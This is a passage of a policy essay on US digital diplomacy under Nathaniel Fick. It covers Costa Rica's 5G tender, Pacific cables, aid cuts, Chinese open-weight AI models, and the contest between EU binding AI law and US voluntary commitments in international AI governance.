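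The network itself took much longer. In May 2025 the state operator, ICE, cancelled its $125 million tender after a series of legal disputes. Excluding Chinese companies had also raised the cost significantly, according to Convergencia Latina's *ICE declares 5G infrastructure bidding process null and void* (2025). TeleInfoToday's *Costa Rica Advances 5G Deployment with Tender Evaluation* reports that Huawei bid in the second tender against Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson.

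ICE chose Ericsson for its 5G network in April 2026. The figure of more than US$220 million in *ICE awards 5G network to Ericsson and adds more than US$220mn* (BNamericas, 2026) presumably covers more than Ericsson's contract, since the award that the national comptroller upheld in July was worth $98 million (Murillo, 2026, *Contraloría resuelve recursos de licitación 5G del ICE, mantiene adjudicación a Ericsson*). Ericsson (2026) announced the deal on 7 August, three years after the decree. The comptroller was still handling a dispute over the data-transport part of the network that autumn, and rejected the appeal (León, 2026, *Contraloría rechaza apelación contra adjudicación de partidas para red 5G del ICE*).

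A trusted supplier won, but it is hard to credit the total-cost argument for that. The decree was meant to keep Chinese prices out of the comparison, and the total should include the cost of three years of delay. Costa Rica was also unusual, as the only Latin American country to have excluded Chinese companies from 5G, according to the University of Navarra article. Even its exclusion was not firm. La Nación's *Se avecina otra millonaria contratación a dedo* describes a plan for ICE to buy Huawei equipment through a Brazilian company without an open tender.

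American methods also changed after Fick left office. In early 2025, the United States revoked the visas of several Costa Rican legislators who had opposed the decree. This is closer to Pompeo's approach than to the affirmative vision, and it makes it harder for Costa Rica's government to present the decree as its own choice.

### Cables in the Pacific

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of 11,400 people, had no undersea cable. The United States joined Australia, New Zealand, Japan and others to pay for one that would link the country to a large Google cable nearby. No company could expect to recover the cost from so few customers, so the project depended on who would pay for it and hardly at all on total cost of ownership.

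Tuvalu is a weak test of persuasion, however, because it was not really a middle-ground state. It recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing, and under a treaty signed in 2023 it needs Australia's agreement for any security-related deal with another country, including one on telecoms.

The larger Pacific project that Fick described to Congress in January 2024 used the same method. President Biden had promised $15 million, subject to congressional approval, for a cable and cybersecurity project with Australia and private companies. Fick said the promise had already led to talks with other funders and discussions about adding cloud services. This approach is appealing because a company pays for the main cable, which it wants anyway, and governments pay only to extend it to places it would otherwise bypass. Fick had also said at the Council that planners chose many cable routes 20 or 25 years ago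 to save money, and that a safer route might now be worth paying more for.

### The assistance fund and the end of USAID

Fick found the existing aid system badly suited to this work. He told the defence reporters that it moved too slowly to respond to a cyberattack, and that much of the money could not go to military or police organisations, which handle cybersecurity in many countries. He wanted a dedicated fund, modelled on the counterterrorism account created after the September 2001 attacks. He wouldn't name a sum, but said he did not mean giving Albania's $25 million to each of 192 countries, which would total $4.8 billion. Ideally, most of the money would come from other aid budgets. He also pointed out that some help costs almost nothing, such as giving a partner an American railway security plan to adapt.

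Congress created the fund in the State Department authorisation act for 2023, but putting money into it was a separate step. In January 2024, Fick was still telling the House subcommittee that funding it would be critical.

Spending the money also required staff. One of Fick's main projects in Southeast Asia was a roadmap for the responsible use of AI, which CDP funded and USAID, the American development agency, carried out. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled most of USAID's programmes by March, and moved what remained of the agency into the State Department on 1 July. Ten days later the department began breaking up CDP too.

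Besides ending projects, the aid cuts weakened Fick's argument about total cost of ownership, under which buyers pay more at the start in return for support years later. That argument depends on the "demonstrated staying power" that he had told Congress was important in the region. A government that has just watched Washington cancel aid programmes halfway through has good reason to doubt the promise of later support. The same doubt does not apply to Ericsson's promise to its customers, because a company's support contract does not depend on American aid.

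### When the alternative is free

Chinese companies release many of their best AI systems as open-weight models, which may cost nothing at first, while most leading American models are available only through paid services. Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers had also built more new versions on Chinese models. Teams from Japan to Africa use Chinese models, and so does Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

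Downloads are an imperfect measure, because one team may download a model many times and never use it. American companies also earn far more from their models. But a middle-ground state that wants a capable system cheaply can now get one without needing a loan.

Running the model still costs money for chips, electricity and staff, so Fick's advice to look at the whole cost applies here too, but it favours the American seller less than it did with networks. A buyer can have another company host an open-weight model, and can switch hosts if the service is poor. American models have one clear advantage. Chan reports that American government testers and others found Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules.

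Political risk may even make the American product less attractive. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models. A foreign ministry that had built a service on either one would have needed a replacement. It would not have faced that risk with a downloaded Chinese model.

The US government's main response is a programme to export the whole AI stack. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer all the layers as one package, with support from federal lenders. In December 2025 Congress raised the commitment limit of one of those lenders, the Development Finance Corporation, from $60 billion to $205 billion. This is much more money than Fick's bureau ever had, and it addresses the problem in the table above. It should help most with data centres. Chinese cloud companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, are expanding in the same emerging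 markets.

The programme has less to offer on models. A country can run a free Chinese model on American chips in an American cloud, and many will see no reason to buy all three as a package. Requiring an American model in the package would mean asking customers to choose sides, which Fick had advised against. Without that requirement, American companies get the revenue from the hardware while local developers learn to build on Qwen or DeepSeek.

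Chan suggests that the government pay or otherwise encourage American companies to release strong open-weight models of their own. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have released some, but he says American labs have less commercial reason to do so. Such models would match the Chinese price and wouldn't require anyone to reject China, so they would suit the affirmative vision better than a bundled package does. But people in China could download them for free too, and the closer the models came to the best American systems, the more they would reduce the Chinese lag that export controls are meant to increase.

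## Allies, Europe and the contest over democratic rules for AI

Fick did not want to make countries choose between Washington and Beijing, and he had similar doubts about an exclusive club of democracies. In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Jared Cohen, then a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, had proposed a "T-12" of leading techno-democracies, including the United States, Japan, India, Israel and several European countries. Fick told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023 that the idea was appealingly simple, but that such a club inevitably becomes about "who's in, who's out". He also said that governments are good at creating new organisations but never shut down the old ones, and that all of them take time and money.

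Fick preferred to bring technology into organisations that already had many members, citing the OECD, a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies. The United States and Britain had launched a Global Forum on Technology there a few months earlier so that dozens of countries could discuss new technologies at an early stage. He hoped it would start with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms' genes. He said the thought of China repeating its Huawei strategy in that field "gives me chills".

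The OECD is an odd answer to the problem of exclusion, though. None of its 38 members in 2023 was African, and India, which would have had a seat in the T-12, is not a member. In Fick's favour, other countries do adopt the OECD's work. The G20, which includes China and India, adopted AI principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's. Covington (2023) notes that the G7, a group of large democracies, built its own draft principles on the same OECD text.

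Fick acknowledged that a broad group, though more legitimate, usually moves more slowly and sometimes achieves less. Diplomats took more than 20 years to produce the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, a set of voluntary norms that every member state has endorsed, while the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in about five months in 2023. Japan then gathered 49 countries and regions into a group of "friends" of the G7 process. Starting with a small group and widening it later is a sensible way to get both speed and support, although the later members endorse a text they did not write.

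Fick called Doreen Bogdan-Martin's 2022 election as head of the International Telecommunication Union, which has 193 member states, his bureau's first win. She beat the Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 and replaced Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official who had led the union for eight years. The union matters because its members negotiate technical standards there. In 2019, Huawei and its Chinese partners used it to propose "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol that Western critics feared would make state control easier. The secretary-general cannot approve or block a standard alone, but she does influence the union's priorities.

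Fick had just taken office at the time of the vote, so most of the credit belongs to the diplomats who campaigned before he arrived. The opposing candidate was also Russian, and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. A Chinese candidate would probably have been much harder to beat.

### Solidarity instead of sovereignty

CDP spent more than a year writing the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), which is organised around this approach to allies and calls it digital solidarity. The department used the term to mean that partners pursue common goals, come to one another's aid and help weaker members strengthen their own skills and defences. Fick told foreign journalists, in a briefing published as the U.S. State Department's *The United States’ International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), that even the most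 powerful countries and the biggest technology companies needed to work with others.

Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, contrasted digital solidarity with "digital sovereignty", JD Supra reported. Digital sovereignty usually means that a government insists on controlling the data, networks and suppliers its citizens depend on. If a European country needed a company to host its hospital records, a government that put sovereignty first might accept only a local one, so that no foreign state could read the records or cut off the service. Under digital solidarity, the government would accept any trusted company from a partner country and agree with that partner on who may see the data. This would give the hospital more choice and probably a lower price, but it only works if the partner stays reliable.

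Lawfare credits Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud executive at CNAS, with first promoting digital solidarity in 2022. Given his background, Europeans have an obvious reason to suspect that the policy serves American companies, which sell most of the world's cloud services and benefit from a policy of buying from trusted partners. According to CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, Adam Segal, who advised CDP on the strategy, said it was meant to promote cooperation among all governments that favour technology that respects rights, not only allies.

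The department conceded in the strategy that its influence abroad depended partly on "consistency and action at home". Fick made the same point at Bowdoin College in November 2024, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Bowdoin Orient's *Ambassador Fick untangles U.S. cybersecurity policy* (2024) quotes him as saying that Slovenia's defence policy should not necessarily depend on "a handful of voters in a particular U.S. state". He was arguing for a steadier America, but a Slovenian official could use the same sentence to argue for digital sovereignty. That official would have a stronger case by late 2026, after the break-up of CDP and the June order against Anthropic.

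### Binding law or voluntary commitments

Fick's definition of digital solidarity, which American Rhetoric reproduces, included a willingness "to strive for aligned regulations and standards". Alignment was difficult on AI because the European Union was writing a law while the White House was collecting promises from companies.

In June 2023 Fick told an audience at the Hudson Institute that the United States had less than a year to build a system of governance for generative AI, according to a paraphrase in The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*. "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957," he said. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. His most immediate worry was disinformation, but he worried more deeply about autonomous weapons and biotechnology. He considered Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and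 Anthropic capable and trustworthy, but was concerned about a "fifth model" that came from a less trustworthy company or that anyone could download.

A year later, leading companies had signed the voluntary commitments, the EU had adopted its AI Act, and President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But most of the European law did not apply yet, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. If Fick wanted rules that could stop a reckless fifth company, no government had them in place by his deadline.

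Politico reported that at G7 talks in Kyoto in October 2023, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, promoted binding law with bans and fines, while Fick promoted voluntary commitments and the use of existing law. Its account of Fick's arguments in the room relies on unnamed attendees, so it deserves less weight than his public statements, though it is consistent with them.

Jourová's case starts from the weakness of voluntary commitments. A company can abandon one when a competitor does, and a company that never signed isn't bound by it. Fick's worry about a fifth model supports her, since the least trustworthy developer is also the least likely to sign. The AI Act, by contrast, applies to every company that sells in the EU. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for others it classes as high-risk, such as software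 that screens job applicants. For the most serious violations, a company can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

EU rules can also affect products outside Europe, because foreign companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) still counted Europe, the United States and China as the three powers that lead digital governance.

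Fick argued that democracies had to protect innovation first, because they would be unable to set any rules if they lost the technological competition. On Tools and Weapons he said that the right path lay between libertarian utopianism and a regulatory approach that had basically guaranteed other parts of the world economic growth "not especially impressive compared to the United States". He didn't name Europe but almost certainly meant it. At Bowdoin he said that he had argued inside the government against pausing AI development. He said that everybody would pause in an ideal world, but that the United States would only have fallen further behind if it had paused alone.

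Speed is the stronger part of this case. The White House got its first signatures in July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before systems like ChatGPT were in wide use, and lawmakers had to add rules for them late in the process. Those rules did not start to apply until August 2025.

His argument about growth is weaker. European productivity began to fall behind American productivity in the mid-1990s, long before the EU passed its main digital laws, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. The argument against a pause doesn't apply to all regulation, because a country can require companies to test their models and report accidents without stopping development. Biden's order imposed reporting requirements on the largest developers.

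The positions were closer than the argument in Kyoto made them appear. Jourová was there partly to launch a public consultation on the G7's voluntary code, and called for global standards that would make AI "human-centric and trusted", according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). Fick told senators that the president wanted Congress to pass a lasting law. He had said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March that a federal privacy law and more accountability for online platforms would "meaningfully close the gap" with Europe. He also put Brussels and Washington on the same side when he told his Bowdoin audience that there were two "operating systems" of regulation in the world, one that respected human rights and one that was authoritarian.

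The G7 leaders agreed on the code on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI to take, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, protecting their systems from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code could satisfy both the United States and the EU. Fick told the Senate that it "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments", while the European Commission, in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), presented it as an addition to the binding rules in the AI Act. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the G7 members' AI rules were highly interoperable, meaning that a company could comply with all of them without too much trouble.

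In 2025 the OECD asked companies to report publicly on how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations did so in the first round. The reports make broken promises easier to notice, but companies are not fined for breaking them. The American approach was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, while a European government that wants to weaken the AI Act has to persuade other governments and the European Parliament.

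### What norms can do about China and Russia

Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, doubted that voluntary rules of any kind were worth much. At the November 2023 hearing he asked whether anybody thought China or Russia would comply with a norm when they saw an advantage in breaking it. He said Russia could not even obey the UN's simplest mandate, not to abuse a neighbour. Fick answered that the State Department was "not naive" about its adversaries, The Washington Times reported.

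Fick had made Risch's point himself. In April he had told the defence reporters that adversaries "tend not to care very much about our norms", including norms they have endorsed. In May 2024 he gave China as an example. He said security researchers around the world had found that China was holding power and water systems at risk in the United States and elsewhere, although it had repeatedly affirmed the UN framework against such behaviour.

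Fick's argument for norms was mostly about allies. He wanted the broadest possible coalition to agree on standards for AI early and then "live by what we say". He thought Washington should have done this with drones while it still had a monopoly on them, choosing rules it would be willing to live under once other countries had them too.

Common norms can help allies act together even if an adversary ignores them. In July 2021, for example, the United States, the EU, NATO and others jointly criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft's email servers. They could cite standards that Beijing had accepted, but Chinese intrusions continued. Fick acknowledged this problem when he said that the United States and its partners were in a "deterrent hole" after adversaries had got away with cyberattacks for 25 years.

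The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a stronger version of Risch's objection, arguing that new rules would disadvantage the United States disproportionately because China has consistently ignored or avoided rules. That would be a serious problem for a rule that limited how capable a model could be, but it is much less of a problem for an agreed way to test models, which places little burden on an honest company and may help it sell abroad.

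The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024, complicates both men's arguments. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. An adversary's endorsement of American language on rights looks like a success for Fick, but China could support the resolution without changing anything it does, because the text is not binding, has no inspectors and leaves out military AI. Risch could fairly say that this proved his point.

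Still, both governments cared about what the rest of the world thought. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and this time the United States was a co-sponsor. Each country apparently preferred supporting the other's text to being seen opposing something so many governments wanted. This influence is modest and affects what governments say more than what they do.

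Rivals may also keep a rule that serves them both. Members of Fick's team met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI safety, after Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks. That November the two presidents said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can easily verify compliance, but neither country has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Risch's objection concerns cases in which a government gains by cheating, and his scepticism about those cases seems right.

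### Who filled the void

Fick had another reason to keep working in slow international organisations. He said that when the United States "leans out" in frustration, its adversaries lean in and fill the void "every single time". He repeated the warning to the Senate without that phrase. The State Department was more careful in the May 2024 strategy, writing only that a lack of American leadership "may allow adversaries to fill the void".

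Washington has since pulled back from international work on AI rules several times. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the declaration said too little about national security. China got an easy chance to look cooperative, but France and India chaired the summit, so leadership was hardly left to Beijing.

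China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization fits the warning better. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025, when China also published a global action plan for AI. China was trying to create a new AI institution under its own leadership while Washington was turning away from such work. However, Xi had already launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month of the Kyoto talks, when American diplomats were very active. China evidently wanted a larger role whether or not the United States withdrew. An American absence may make it easier for China to find members, but that is a smaller claim than Fick's.

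Most UN members went ahead with work on AI governance without the United States. In September 2024, while Fick was in office, governments agreed to create a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Fick's warning is therefore incomplete, because allies can also fill a void left by the United States.

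In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet. The withdrawal will probably leave the coalition's remaining democracies with less money and influence. China is not a member and could not plausibly take over.

In other ways, the United States stayed engaged in international discussions of AI in 2026. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, it joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a non-binding declaration. It also took part in the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, where leaders stressed the safety of children who talk to chatbots, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral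 joined them. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a shift from the broad principles of 2023 to more sensitive questions. Access had become a pressing one because the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic's models three days before the summit began, and allies now had to ask whether the United States would let them keep using its best systems.

Europe's retreat from part of its own law fits Fick's warning least, because no rival pushed the EU aside. Most of the EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, but had also banned apps that make fake nude images. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, had already warned that the EU could lose its credibility as a setter of norms if it turned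 towards deregulation. European companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late. Pressure from Washington may also have contributed to the delay.

The delay gives some support to Fick's view that heavy regulation has drawbacks a government will eventually feel, but it does not show that voluntary commitments would have worked better. The EU and the United States may now be moving towards similar rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Axios (2026) that safeguards similar to the EU's were emerging in the United States through state laws and court cases. California, for example, has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, although Congress has never done so. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that governments differ on whether they want to harmonise rules globally, and on what terms.
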